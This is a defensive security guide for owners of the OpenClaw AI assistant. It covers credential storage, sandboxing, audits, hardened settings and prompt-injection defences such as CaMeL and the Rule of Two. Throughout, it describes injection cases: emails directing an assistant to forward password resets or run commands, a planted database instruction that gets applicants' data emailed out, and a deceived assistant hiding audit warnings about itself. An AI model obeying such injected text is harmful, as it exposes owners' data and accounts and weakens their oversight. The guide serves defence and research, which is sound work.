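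A separate account is free but takes some care to set up. A virtual machine uses memory and disk space, and a second computer costs money and needs its own updates. All four make it less convenient to work with files from the owner's desktop. None of them limits what the assistant can do in an online account, so a separate computer logged in to the owner's main mailbox still gives a deceived assistant access to all of the mail.

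OpenClaw can also run commands on another machine over SSH, a standard way of operating a computer remotely. It copies the workspace there once and does not automatically copy changes back. This keeps altered files off the owner's machine, but the owner has to retrieve any useful results.

Its September documentation also describes cloud workers, which are temporary rented machines for coding tasks. A worker has no lasting keys to the model provider or GitHub. Its credentials expire after ten minutes, and the gateway makes its model calls. An attacker who controls a worker can still misuse the work and files sent to it, but has less to steal for later use.

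### Where the credentials are

OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the assistant's data folder may contain secrets. The table lists the main locations as of September 2026 and the likely consequences if someone copies their contents.

| Location | What it can contain | What a thief may gain |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | Gateway tokens, chat bot tokens, provider settings | Control of a reachable gateway or a chat bot |
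| Credentials folder | WhatsApp login files and sender lists | Access to the WhatsApp account and a list of trusted contacts |
| Shared database | Login tokens for connected services | Use of those services without the password |
| Each assistant's database | Model provider logins and conversation transcripts | Paid model use, private messages and passwords pasted into chats |
| Sandbox workspaces | Copies of files from earlier tasks | Documents the owner may have forgotten |

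Malware that steals files only has to run under a system account that can read the data folder, without deceiving the assistant or finding a flaw in the gateway. DEV Community's *How to Stop Storing OpenClaw API Keys in Plaintext* reports a finding by the security company Hudson Rock that a variant of the Vidar malware took an OpenClaw settings file on 13 February 2026. The stolen data included keys for language models. Hudson Rock's technology chief expected criminals to develop modules specifically for OpenClaw, as they had for Chrome and Telegram. One reported theft and a prediction do not show how common such thefts are.

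The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warned that OpenClaw stored tokens and keys in unencrypted files. The association recommended using the operating system's keychain, which encrypts secrets and controls which programs can request them.

Owners can restrict the data folder so that other system accounts cannot read it, and OpenClaw's repair command can help. Malware running under the same account as the assistant can still read the folder. Full-disk encryption protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but programs can read the files normally once the owner has unlocked the disk. Running the assistant under its own system account protects better against malware that enters through the owner's ordinary browsing, provided the malware does not gain administrator rights.

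### Keeping keys away from the model

OpenClaw can replace a key in its settings with a reference to a value stored elsewhere. This keeps the key out of files that owners often share or show to the model. According to OpenClaw, the reference does not isolate the assistant from the key. If an old copy remains in a readable file, the model can run a command to read it. The owner therefore has to remove old copies, and OpenClaw has an audit command that searches for them.

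OpenClaw 2.0 added masked prompts, according to TechSpot. When the assistant needs a password or key, the owner types it into a separate field, which keeps it out of the chat and the model's context window. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* explains that the gateway saves it in a secret store and does not display protected values again. The store also has a category of values that the assistant can read. If an owner puts a password in that category, a deceived model could print or send it.

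The store can work with a proxy, a program that handles outgoing connections for the assistant's commands:

1. The owner saves a key and names the websites that may receive it.
2. A command receives a placeholder instead of the real key.
3. The command sends its request through the proxy.
4. The proxy substitutes the real key only if the request is going to a permitted website.

An attacker who persuades the model to send the placeholder somewhere else gets text that does not work as a key. But the attacker may still get the assistant to misuse the key at the permitted website, for example by running up charges or deleting data. The owner also has to set up each destination separately.

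In October 2026, the proxy was off by default and did not work for commands in OpenClaw's sandbox. Those commands could not use protected keys from the store. An owner who needs such a key may be tempted to run the command outside the sandbox, where it can read more files. The proxy can also restrict which other sites commands contact, but a program that ignores the proxy settings can connect directly. Hermes Agent has an optional proxy that works for commands in Docker. According to OpenClaw, neither project's proxy can replace process and network isolation.

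### Limiting what a stolen login can do

The owner can give the assistant its own accounts instead of sharing theirs. For example, the owner can forward selected messages to a separate mailbox, so a thief who steals the assistant's login sees only those messages and cannot use the owner's main address to reset other passwords. OpenClaw advises companies whose employees share an assistant not to log it in to personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager. The same separation makes sense for an individual, although the assistant will be less useful without some of the owner's information.

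Narrow permissions reduce the loss further. An assistant that only reports tomorrow's appointments can use read-only access to a calendar. A thief who copies its token could then read the appointments but not change or delete them. Auth0, a company that sells login software, recommends returning permissions to the minimum from time to time, because people tend to grant access for one task and leave it in place. It also suggests having a quick way to disconnect the assistant from its services.

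A spending limit caps the financial loss from a stolen key if the model provider enforces it promptly. With a $20 monthly limit, a thief can run up roughly $20 of charges in a month. The limit doesn't protect private data, and if the owner sets it too low, the assistant may stop working before the month ends.

After a theft, the owner has to revoke the keys with each provider and log out stolen chat sessions, because deleting the malware or the copied file does not invalidate the credentials. For the gateway, OpenClaw recommends setting a new token, restarting the software and confirming that the old token no longer works. Using a separate key for each service lets the owner replace one without disrupting the rest.

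### The defaults in OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw 2.0 made some mistakes less likely. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the setup program stops an installation that would expose the gateway to the network without a login. According to TechSpot, the release also adds optional support for the password manager 1Password, makes approvals expire when an automation's behaviour changes, and shows a plugin's origin before installation.

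The sandbox remained off by default, and commands still ran on the gateway's machine without a prompt. The Register also criticized the new secret store for not encrypting its contents on disk. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a machine-written summary of The Register's article, repeats the points about the sandbox and the store.

These defaults weaken each other's protection. Masked prompts keep a new password out of the conversation, but a command outside the sandbox usually has the same file access as the gateway and may be able to read the password from disk if the store is unencrypted. Encryption would help against someone who obtains only a copy of the file. It would help less against malware on a running machine if the decryption key were stored nearby, as it might be for a gateway that has to restart unattended.

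According to Help Net Security, version 2.0 speeds up its browser app by saving part of the conversation history unencrypted in the browser's profile, which leaves another copy of private data to protect. The setup program also searches the machine for existing logins to Codex, ChatGPT and Claude, and for keys and local models, then tests the owner's choice before saving it. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to connect the assistant to an account the owner already uses for other work instead of creating a limited one.

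OpenClaw's developers have a practical reason for leaving the sandbox off by default. New owners would otherwise need Docker or another sandbox system, and many tasks would fail until they shared folders or enabled the network. But version 2.0 made installation easier, so it is likely to attract people who don't know they need to configure these protections. Turning the sandbox on by default and clearly asking before sharing each extra folder would suit those owners better, even if experienced users found it tedious.

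### NanoClaw, OpenShell and NemoClaw

NanoClaw has container isolation built in, so owners do not have to add it. VentureBeat, in its coverage of OpenClaw 2.0, judged that NanoClaw had a smaller attack surface, meaning fewer places where an attacker could try to get in. A smaller program is also easier to review. A manipulated model can still misuse any folders and accounts the owner connects to the container.

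OpenShell, from the chip company NVIDIA, is a system for managing sandboxes. OpenClaw can use it to run commands and file tools while the gateway stays outside. In May 2026, OpenClaw's OpenShell connection offered two ways to handle files:

- The default mirror mode copies the workspace into the sandbox before each command and copies the changes back afterwards. This is convenient, but a harmful command's changes to those files also return to the owner's machine.
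- Remote mode copies the workspace once and then works on the sandbox's copy. Later changes stay there unless the owner retrieves them, and deleting the sandbox removes that copy.

OpenClaw's sandboxed browser did not work with OpenShell at that time. OpenShell's own settings controlled network access, so owners could not assume it was off by default, as it was in OpenClaw's Docker container.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw, including its gateway, inside OpenShell. This can also contain a malicious plugin or a flaw in the gateway, which OpenClaw's ordinary sandbox does not. The gateway still needs to contact messaging services and a language model, so the sandbox cannot block all network traffic. OpenClaw's developers say that owners who already run OpenShell can use its sandboxes without putting the whole assistant inside one. That setup can contain commands, but it leaves the gateway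 and its plugins on the host.

Zhao, Shapira, Wang and their colleagues tested their attacks on OpenClaw but not on NanoClaw or NemoClaw, so the case for these alternatives rests on their design rather than measured attack rates.

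## Keeping untrusted text apart from powerful tools

Approvals and sandboxes limit a harmful command after the model has requested it. An owner can also act earlier by controlling which data and tools the model has while it reads a stranger's text. If the assistant that reads email has no command tool, an email cannot make it run a command, even if it completely deceives the model.

McCauley and colleagues hold that a model cannot control access once untrusted text has entered its context window. In May 2026, OpenClaw advised owners to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the damage it could then do.

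### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one assistant:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", calls this combination the lethal trifecta. For example, an attacker could email an assistant and ask it to forward the owner's password-reset messages. The attacker's email is the untrusted content, the mailbox holds the private data, and forwarding sends that data to the attacker. The theft fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three.

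Owners can assemble the combination without noticing. Willison describes a GitHub connector that supplied all three by itself, because it could read public bug reports and private code and propose changes in public. Ways to send data out are especially easy to overlook. An assistant can leak data by fetching a web address, loading an image or offering the owner a link, since the address can contain the data. When researchers reported such attacks on commercial assistants, the companies usually responded by blocking the channel that let the data out.

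The trifecta describes data theft, so breaking it does not stop every attack. An assistant that cannot send data out may still be able to delete the owner's photographs, and one without private data may still be able to run an attacker's program.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and extends it to actions that change something. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

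- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check. Meta's example is an assistant that manages email. Its developer could remove A by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, or B by running it in a test environment with no real data. To restrict C, the developer could let it send mail only to trusted recipients unless the owner approves the draft.

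All four assistants in the table read web pages. They differ in what else they can do.

| Other abilities | Lethal trifecta? | Does the Rule of Two allow it to work unsupervised? | What a deceived model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the owner's files and send email | Yes | No | Send the files to an attacker |
| Read and delete the owner's files, with no way to send data out | No | No | Delete the files |
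| Run commands on a rented server that is online but holds nothing private | No | Yes | Run an attacker's program and attack other machines |
| Read the owner's files, with no way to change or send anything | No | Yes | Give the owner false answers |

The rented server shows a gap in Meta's rule. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objects that untrusted input and the power to change state can together cause harm, even without access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta claims only that the rule prevents the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and recommends combining it with other precautions. The command tool is dangerous whenever the same model reads untrusted text, so an owner concerned about remote code execution needs a stricter rule for that tool.

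On the owner's computer, a command tool outside a sandbox gives the assistant both B and C, so it has all three properties as soon as it opens a web page.

Meta allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it can browse the internet first, then disable outside communication before it opens internal systems. A personal assistant would also have to disable the tools that change files at that point, because the web page's text is still in the context window.

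Starting a new session removes that text, but persistent memory can bring some of it back. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* therefore adds persistent memory to Willison's list as a fourth item. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* argues that three features of OpenClaw amplify the risks of AI agents in general: persistent memory, broad permissions and user-controlled configuration. Willison's list differs in that removing any one of its three items blocks a particular kind of theft.

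### A reader without tools

One way to separate text from tools is to have a model without tools read the text and report only a few fixed facts:

1. The software gives an email to the reader, a model that cannot call any tools.
2. The reader fills in a form with, for example, one of four categories and a date within the next year.
3. Ordinary code rejects any value that the form does not allow.
4. The assistant with tools receives the completed form but never the email.

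The attacker may be able to make the reader choose the wrong category or date, but the form has no room for an instruction. Four categories and 365 dates give 1,460 possible answers, or about 10.5 bits, roughly as much as one or two typed characters. A free-text field of a few hundred characters could hold a complete instruction.

In its May guidance, OpenClaw recommended a looser version, in which a reader agent without tools summarizes untrusted content for the main assistant. The reader can't run commands, but an attacker can trick it into repeating an instruction in the summary. The main assistant, which does have tools, then reads that instruction.

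### A plan fixed before the text arrives

Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern also uses a reader without tools, and adds a planner that chooses the tool calls before any outside text arrives. The owner might ask, for example, "Find the notes from Monday's meeting and send Julie a summary."

1. The planner sees this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has the reader summarize them and sends the result to Julie.
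2. The software runs the program and stores the notes under a label. The planner can refer to the label but never sees the notes.
3. The reader summarizes the notes.
4. The software sends the summary to Julie, as the program specifies.

An instruction hidden in the notes cannot add a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also derives this property for this design. But the notes can affect the data in a planned call. If the program looks up Julie's address in the notes, whoever wrote them can substitute another address, and the software will send the summary there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also distinguishes between protecting the sequence of actions and protecting the data they use.

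### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes two labels on every value, one for its sources and one for who may read it.

In the example, the address would carry a label showing that it came from the notes. The summary would carry the notes' labels too, because the reader produced it from them. Before sending the email, the software would check the labels against a rule, such as "send private notes only to people who may read them", and block the email if the address belonged to anyone else.

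Labels can miss an attacker's influence when outside text determines which part of the plan runs. Suppose the program sets a reply to "yes" if an email contains the word "urgent" and to "no" otherwise. The sender chooses the reply by including or omitting the word, but both replies come from the planner's trusted program, so neither carries the sender's label. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that labels that track data but not such choices cannot protect every plan. The paper did not model CaMeL's strict mode, which is intended to close this gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that developers often relax this kind of tracking to keep a system usable.

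*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL stopped nearly all injections while task performance remained comparable. In April 2025, Willison welcomed CaMeL as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress" towards a robust solution.

### CaMeL with several agents

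CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The researchers asked a coordinating agent to message a colleague named Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants' details. The coordinating agent got the details from a database agent, had them summarized, and asked a notification agent to send the summary.

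The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. It did not change the plans of the coordinating or database agents, but the coordinating agent put the summary in its written request to the notification agent. That agent's planner trusted the whole request, including the planted instruction, and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. OpenClaw's recommended reader creates a similar risk if the main assistant treats its summary as a trustworthy request.

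Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if any agent in such a group can receive untrusted text from a tool, some user request will let that text shape an agent's instructions. The proof assumes that agents can use all their tools and pass the results on. If the agent that receives the text can give work to another agent, it can include the text in that agent's instructions. If it can only report to an agent above it, that agent can include the report in its next request.

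Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of values. The receiving planner sees the instruction but not the values. The software rejects an instruction that contains anything derived from a tool's output, so the coordinating agent has to pass the summary as a value.

They tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The attack figures below come from MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model in each setup. The task figures come from 112 harmless tasks in the AssetOpsBench benchmark and show the percentage-point change from running without CaMeL.

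| Protection | Successful attacks, all five models | Task success, all five models | Task success, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | Baseline | Baseline |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points lower | 13.4 points lower |
| multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points lower | 14.3 points lower |

CaMeL itself causes most of the loss, and multi-CaMeL adds little. The stronger models lose less, probably because they are better at writing a program to handle results they have not seen.

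The security benefit of CaMeL varies even more between models. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On this benchmark, CaMeL made GPT-5.5 complete fewer tasks without measurably improving its security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test.

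The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about data to test the fixed plans alone, so the results don't show how well those rules would stop an attacker from changing the recipient or amount of a planned payment. MultiAgentDojo covers email, calendars, files, banking and travel, much like a personal assistant's work, but all of its tools are simulated. It does not test a live assistant with persistent memory, third-party skills and a shell.

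### Splitting a mail and file assistant in two

Suppose an owner wants an assistant to summarize mail from strangers and manage files on the owner's computer. A single assistant would have all three of Meta's properties, so the owner sets up two assistants with separate memories.

The mail assistant can read the mailbox, but it cannot send mail, browse the web, run commands or open the owner's files. The owner also removes its tools for changing gateway settings, scheduling jobs, and starting or messaging other sessions, as OpenClaw recommended in May for any agent that handles untrusted content. With those tools, the mail assistant might be able to get the file assistant to act for it. The file assistant can run commands and manage files, but it takes requests only from the owner and never reads mail or web pages.

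The owner allows two kinds of output from the mail assistant:

- The owner receives a summary of each email. The software displays it as plain text, without clickable links or images that load automatically.
- The file assistant receives a record with a message number, a date and one of four categories: invoice, appointment, personal or other. The software assigns the number, and code rejects anything that does not fit the form.

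The file assistant sends nothing back. The software saves attachments under their message numbers, because a stranger could put an instruction in a filename. It keeps them in a folder that the file assistant's commands cannot read. When the owner writes, "File this month's invoices," the file assistant selects the matching records and asks the software to move those attachments to another folder that the file assistant cannot read.

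| What an attacker's email tries to do | Result after the split |
|---|---|
| Make the assistant download and run a program | Fails, because the mail assistant has no command tool and the record cannot carry the instruction |
| Make it delete the owner's files | Fails for the same reason |
| Make it forward other emails | Fails, because the mail assistant cannot send anything outside |
| Have an attachment filed as an invoice | Can succeed, because the attacker can influence the category |
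| Hide or distort another sender's email | Can succeed if the mail assistant reads both in one session |
| Mislead the owner with a false summary | Can succeed |

These results assume that the software enforces the restrictions. If both assistants use the same gateway, a flaw in it could let an attacker cross from one to the other. The owner can reduce this risk by giving each assistant its own gateway and system account, as OpenClaw recommends for users who don't trust each other.

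The owner can stop one email from distorting the summary of another by having the mail assistant summarize each message in a new session without memory. This requires more model calls and loses some context, such as the earlier messages in a conversation.

A false summary is harder to prevent. An email could make the mail assistant report that the landlord has changed bank accounts, and the owner might then send the rent to a thief. The summary could also claim that the computer needs a repair and include a command for the owner to give the file assistant. If the owner does so, the attacker's text reaches the command tool with the owner's authority. Showing the real sender's address beside each summary would help, provided the software takes it from the email account and the model cannot alter it. The owner should still read the original email before paying money or running a command.

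The split also prevents some useful work. If Anna emails to ask for a signed contract, neither assistant can both find the file and send it to her. The owner has to read the request, ask the file assistant for the contract, and attach it to a reply.

### Fixed tasks and open-ended requests

A planner works well when it can predict the steps. Sorting invoices is similar every month, so a developer can define the permitted fields once and check them carefully. But if the owner asks an assistant to "do what my accountant's email asks", the email determines the steps, and the planner has to write its program without reading the email. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* identifies these as tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle.

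OpenClaw can adapt to results as it works, as Wang and colleagues describe, and part of its appeal is that it can handle requests of this kind. A fixed plan can include alternatives for results the planner expects, but not for a surprise such as an unfamiliar error message. The planner also needs to know the format of a tool's output in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. Doing so is manageable for a small set of tools but harder for an assistant that installs skills from many authors.

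The best reason to accept the loss is that a mail assistant with no command tool cannot run commands, even if an attacker keeps rewriting an email until the model obeys it. Willison considers a defence that catches 95% of attacks a failure by web security standards, because attackers can look for the other 5%. The owner can do the occasional unpredictable task by hand, while a single harmful command could expose years of private files. Trend Micro also concludes that some tasks may be too risky to delegate, and questions whether people should let agents handle financial transactions.

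The best argument against the split between assistants is that it would inconvenience the owner every week, while a successful attack might never happen. Even the strongest models completed noticeably fewer tasks with CaMeL, and nearly all of the benchmark's attacks failed against them without it. An owner who finds the split too restrictive may start copying text between the assistants or give the mail assistant more tools, which removes much of the protection. That owner may be better off with a single assistant on a separate computer that has limited accounts and holds nothing irreplaceable.

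The case for refusing the split is persuasive when the assistant can reach only data and accounts the owner could tolerate losing. The case is much weaker when the assistant reads strangers' mail and runs commands on the owner's main computer, because without the split, safety depends on the model resisting every attack. The owner of such an assistant should accept the split and handle requests like Anna's personally.

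## What an owner should review

Before changing any settings, an owner should write down what the assistant can do now. Five questions cover the main routes to a harmful command:

1. Who can message it? Include every channel and group, and anyone the owner approved for a single occasion.
2. What outside text does it read? Include attachments, quoted messages and whatever its scheduled jobs open overnight.
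3. What can it run? Note where commands run and which of them need approval.
4. Which accounts and files can it reach? Include the websites where its browser is logged in.
5. What does it remember? Include its operating rules, heartbeat checklist and scheduled jobs as well as its memory files.

The owner should read the answers together, because the risk comes from their combination.

OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook*, from late November 2026, recommends a similar inventory before an owner opens the assistant to more people or networks. Its inventory also includes the system account that runs the gateway, how clients log in, and where the settings and credentials are backed up. Owners should get this information directly from the settings, because the model's description of its own permissions may be wrong.

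### The order of repairs

OpenClaw's *Running the security audit*, from September 2026, gives this order for fixing problems:

1. Open messaging combined with tools
2. A gateway that is exposed to a network or has no login
3. Browser control that other machines can reach
4. Files that other accounts on the machine can read or change
5. Plugins the owner does not explicitly trust
6. The choice of model

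The list is ordered roughly by how much an attacker needs, starting with the least. If anyone can message an assistant that has shell access, a stranger can run commands just by asking. Attacking an exposed gateway usually requires a stolen token or a flaw, unless the gateway has no login. Anyone who reaches the remote browser control can act in any account the browser is logged in to, without knowing the password. In May, OpenClaw advised giving the assistant its own browser profile, with sync and the password manager turned off if possible. File permissions come later because an attacker must already have an account or a program on the machine to exploit them. The model comes last because a better one is less likely to be deceived, but an attacker who does deceive it can still use the same tools.

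An owner could reasonably review these items in a different order. A public gateway without a login should come before open messaging, because an attacker who controls the gateway can undo every other fix. On a laptop with a single user account, a questionable plugin is more urgent than file permissions, because the plugin already runs with the gateway's access. An outdated version of the assistant should come before either, because some old flaws let attackers bypass the settings under review.

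The list's first item doesn't apply to assistants that only their owner can message, but a web page can still lead to a shell command on these assistants. Their owners should separate outside text from the command tool as soon as they have closed any network exposure. The list also omits memory and scheduled jobs, so the owner has to add them.

### What the built-in audit checks

The command `openclaw security audit` checks an installation for known mistakes. According to OpenClaw's *Security CLI*, from October, the ordinary audit reads settings and file permissions without loading every plugin. With the `--deep` option, it also tries a live connection to the gateway and runs the plugins' own security checks.

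OpenClaw's *Security audit checks* lists findings by severity. The critical ones include a channel that accepts direct messages from anyone, a gateway that can be reached remotely without a login, and a settings file that other accounts can change. Warnings include a gateway password shorter than 24 characters and a data folder that iCloud or Dropbox syncs. The deep audit also checks plugins and skills for suspicious code.

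OpenClaw's checks can report a warning or a critical finding when commands run without approval. OpenClaw describes the warning as a comment on the general setup, not proof of a bug. The catalogue of checks ties the finding to explicitly chosen settings, so an owner who has never changed the command settings may see no warning even when approvals are off.

The `--fix` option makes only a few repairs. It changes open group policies to allowlists and stops other accounts on the machine from reading or changing sensitive files. For WhatsApp groups, it may fill the new allowlist with senders from an existing one, so the owner should check who is on the new list. It does not replace passwords or keys, disable tools, change the gateway's network exposure, or remove plugins and skills. OpenClaw's July list of repairs also included turning the masking of secrets in logs back on, but the September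 and October descriptions leave this out, so owners should now check that setting themselves.

### What a clean result does not show

A clean audit means only that the software found none of the mistakes it looked for. The published list of checks is not exhaustive, but it includes none that reads the contents of memory files or scheduled jobs. A false note in memory about the owner's "usual maintenance" would pass the audit, and so would an approved contact whose account a thief has taken over.

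The deep scan reads at most 500 source files per plugin or skill and skips files larger than 1 MiB. An attacker could exploit the size limit with an oversized file, like the one Unit 42 found in a skill. The audit reports when it leaves files unchecked, and the owner then has to inspect them or remove the package.

An owner can hide audit findings they have accepted, but nobody can suppress the notice that some findings are hidden. In October, the assistant could change which findings were hidden by running a shell command, which needed approval only if ordinary commands did. By default, they did not, so a deceived assistant could hide a warning about its own settings. An owner who sees the notice but hasn't hidden anything should treat it as a possible sign of compromise.

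An audit run on a compromised machine is weak evidence, because an attacker with enough access can alter the audit program or its output.

### A restrictive starting configuration

OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines*, from September, contains a configuration that blocks most tools and lets the owner restore them one at a time. The table explains its settings.

| Setting | Effect | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
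| `gateway.mode: "local"` and `gateway.bind: "loopback"` | Only programs on the same machine can connect to the gateway | A phone app needs a private tunnel |
| `gateway.auth` in token mode | Clients must present a token | The owner must replace the example with a long random value |
| `session.dmScope: "per-channel-peer"` | Each sender has a separate conversation on each channel | The owner's WhatsApp and Telegram chats no longer share a history |
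| `tools.profile: "messaging"` | The assistant starts with a set of tools for chat | The owner has to add other tools individually |
| `tools.deny` | Removes automation, command and file tools, and the tools that start or message other sessions | The assistant cannot schedule jobs, organize files or delegate work |
| `tools.fs.workspaceOnly: true` | Keeps file tools inside the assistant's working folder | It matters only once the owner restores file tools, and does not confine shell commands |
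| `tools.exec` with `security: "deny"` and `ask: "always"` | Refuses every command, and keeps prompts on if the owner later lifts the refusal | Harmless diagnostic commands fail too |
| `tools.elevated.enabled: false` | Closes the option that runs commands outside the sandbox | Tasks that need the host machine fail |
| `tools.sessions.visibility: "agent"` | Limits session tools to this assistant's own conversations | Those can include conversations with other senders |
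| `tools.agentToAgent.enabled: false` | Turns off ordinary access between assistants | One assistant cannot consult another |
| `dmPolicy: "pairing"` for WhatsApp | Unknown senders need the owner's approval | Other channels keep their own settings |
| `groups` for WhatsApp, with `"*"` and `requireMention: true` | The assistant responds in groups only when someone mentions it | The asterisk accepts every group |

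The setting in the last row is more permissive than it appears. According to OpenClaw's May guidance, a list of groups also works as an allowlist, and an asterisk keeps all groups allowed. The separate check on senders still applies, but the configuration leaves that check at its default. An owner who uses the assistant in only one group should name that group, or turn groups off if they don't use it in any.

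The main protections were still current in late November. The minimum configuration in the exposure runbook keeps the local address, the token, separate conversations, the messaging profile and the refusal of commands. It adds a sandbox for every session except the main one. An owner who later restores the command tool should sandbox the main session too.

Older examples may no longer work, because some setting names have changed. The setting that lists forbidden commands for connected devices was called `gateway.nodes.denyCommands` in May and `gateway.nodes.commands.deny` by September. Owners can check their version with `openclaw config schema`, which prints the settings the software accepts. OpenClaw's *Configuration reference* tells readers to trust this output over the reference page.

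OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that if the assistant runs in a container and the owner omits the address setting, the gateway listens on all of the container's network addresses. Whether outsiders can reach it depends on the container's network. The explicit local address in this configuration stops the gateway from listening on all addresses, but it also blocks the usual ways of connecting to a container from outside.

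The configuration does not filter what the model reads, including quoted messages, and it leaves the messaging tool able to write to other conversations.

### One laptop, before and after

Suppose an owner runs OpenClaw on the laptop that also holds their tax records and work documents. The assistant uses the owner's WhatsApp number. It answers the owner, the owner's brother, whom the owner has approved, and everyone in a cycling group whose policy is set to open. It can read and send mail from the owner's main account, search the web, open pages, and run any command on the laptop without asking. Each morning, a job in the main conversation summarizes the inbox. The gateway listens locally and has an 11-character password. The assistant's data folder is in Dropbox, and two of its five skills have gone unused for months.

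The audit would probably report the group's access to commands as critical and warn about the password and the Dropbox folder. The automatic repair would close the group to unlisted senders and tighten file permissions, but leave the password, the folder's location and the shell as they were. The owner would not learn from either that a stranger's email could lead to a command.

The owner uses the shell mainly to rename and resize photographs, so they create a second assistant for that work. It runs commands in a container, and the owner reaches it only from the dashboard on the laptop. The original assistant keeps WhatsApp, mail and web search, and the two assistants cannot message each other.

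| Part | Change | Function lost | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Only the owner can message the assistant, which gets its own number and can reply only in the current conversation | The brother and the group cannot use it, and it cannot write to people for the owner | A thief could take over the owner's WhatsApp account |
| Shell | The chat assistant loses it; the photo assistant's container has no network and only a folder of copied photographs | The owner cannot run commands from a phone or have the assistant install software | A bad command could ruin the copies, or exploit a flaw in the container |
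| Gateway login | A random 64-character token replaces the password | None, once the owner has updated each client | Malware could steal the token |
| Mail | The assistant can only read a separate mailbox, to which the owner forwards selected messages | It cannot send mail or search old messages | An email could produce a false summary, and a thief could read the forwarded mail |
| Web | The assistant can search but not open pages | It cannot summarize full articles | Search results could mislead it, and queries could contain private text |
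| Data folder | The owner moves it out of Dropbox and keeps an encrypted backup | Settings no longer synchronize automatically | Malware under the same system account could read it |
| Skills | The owner removes two, then reads and pins the other three | None in daily use | The owner could miss a harmful instruction |
| Memory and schedule | The owner deletes unexplained entries and gives the morning job a separate session that cannot save memories | The job does not know about recent chats | A plausible false memory could remain |

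The owner gives up the most with the shell and mail changes, but they remove the most serious risk, since an email can no longer make the assistant run a program on the laptop. Search is a compromise because the chat assistant still holds private mail, reads strangers' text and sends queries to a search company. Search queries are a more limited way for data to leak than opening a web address chosen by an attacker, but an owner who forwards medical or legal mail should move search to another assistant. A flaw in the assistants' shared gateway could still undo the separation between them.

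The owner should then test the restrictions with real attempts. A message from an unapproved phone should get no answer, or only a pairing code if pairing is on. If the owner asks the chat assistant to create a file on the desktop, no file should appear, whatever the model replies. The photo assistant should fail when asked to download a web page. An ordinary WhatsApp question from the owner should still get an answer.

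### Updates, logs and repeat reviews

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) recommends installing security fixes immediately and waiting three to five days for updates that only add features, so that other people have time to discover faults. New versions of OpenClaw often appear before the wait is over, so the owner has to read the notes for each skipped version in case it contains a security fix. A long-term support release involves fewer such decisions.

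An owner should read OpenClaw's release notes and advisories as well as alerts from vulnerability databases, which may miss low-risk improvements announced without a CVE number, the public identifier that many alert services use. Zheng and colleagues recommend backing up the settings and important data before an update. Afterwards, the owner should run OpenClaw's repair command and the audit, and check that the restrictions still hold.

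Logs can show commands the owner never asked for, but they can also contain private messages and secrets. By default, the gateway writes its log to a temporary folder, which some systems empty on restart. An owner who wants a history should copy the logs to a private folder. Zheng and colleagues also suggest checking the model provider's usage page weekly, since an unexpected charge may be a sign of a loop or a stolen key.

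A new contact, channel, skill, account or tool can change the answers to the five questions, so the owner needs to repeat the review after each addition. OpenClaw advises loosening one control at a time and testing it before loosening the next. If something breaks or an unexpected sender gets through, the owner then knows which change to reverse.

### After a suspected compromise

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells owners to stop the gateway, close its outside access, replace its credentials, examine the logs and run the deep audit. It has no steps for poisoned memory, scheduled jobs, using a clean machine or rebuilding the system. A fuller response would go in this order:

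1. Disconnect the machine from the network and stop the gateway. On a Mac, the owner may have to stop the OpenClaw app too, because it can supervise the gateway. The owner should not ask the assistant to investigate itself.
2. Copy the logs and the whole data folder to a separate drive before restarting or deleting anything. Newer versions keep conversations in databases, so copying only the older transcript files could miss the relevant session.
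3. From a clean phone or computer, change the passwords of connected accounts, starting with the main mailbox, and log out unknown devices. Revoke the keys for model providers and other services, and unlink the assistant in WhatsApp. New passwords typed on the infected machine could go straight to the attacker.
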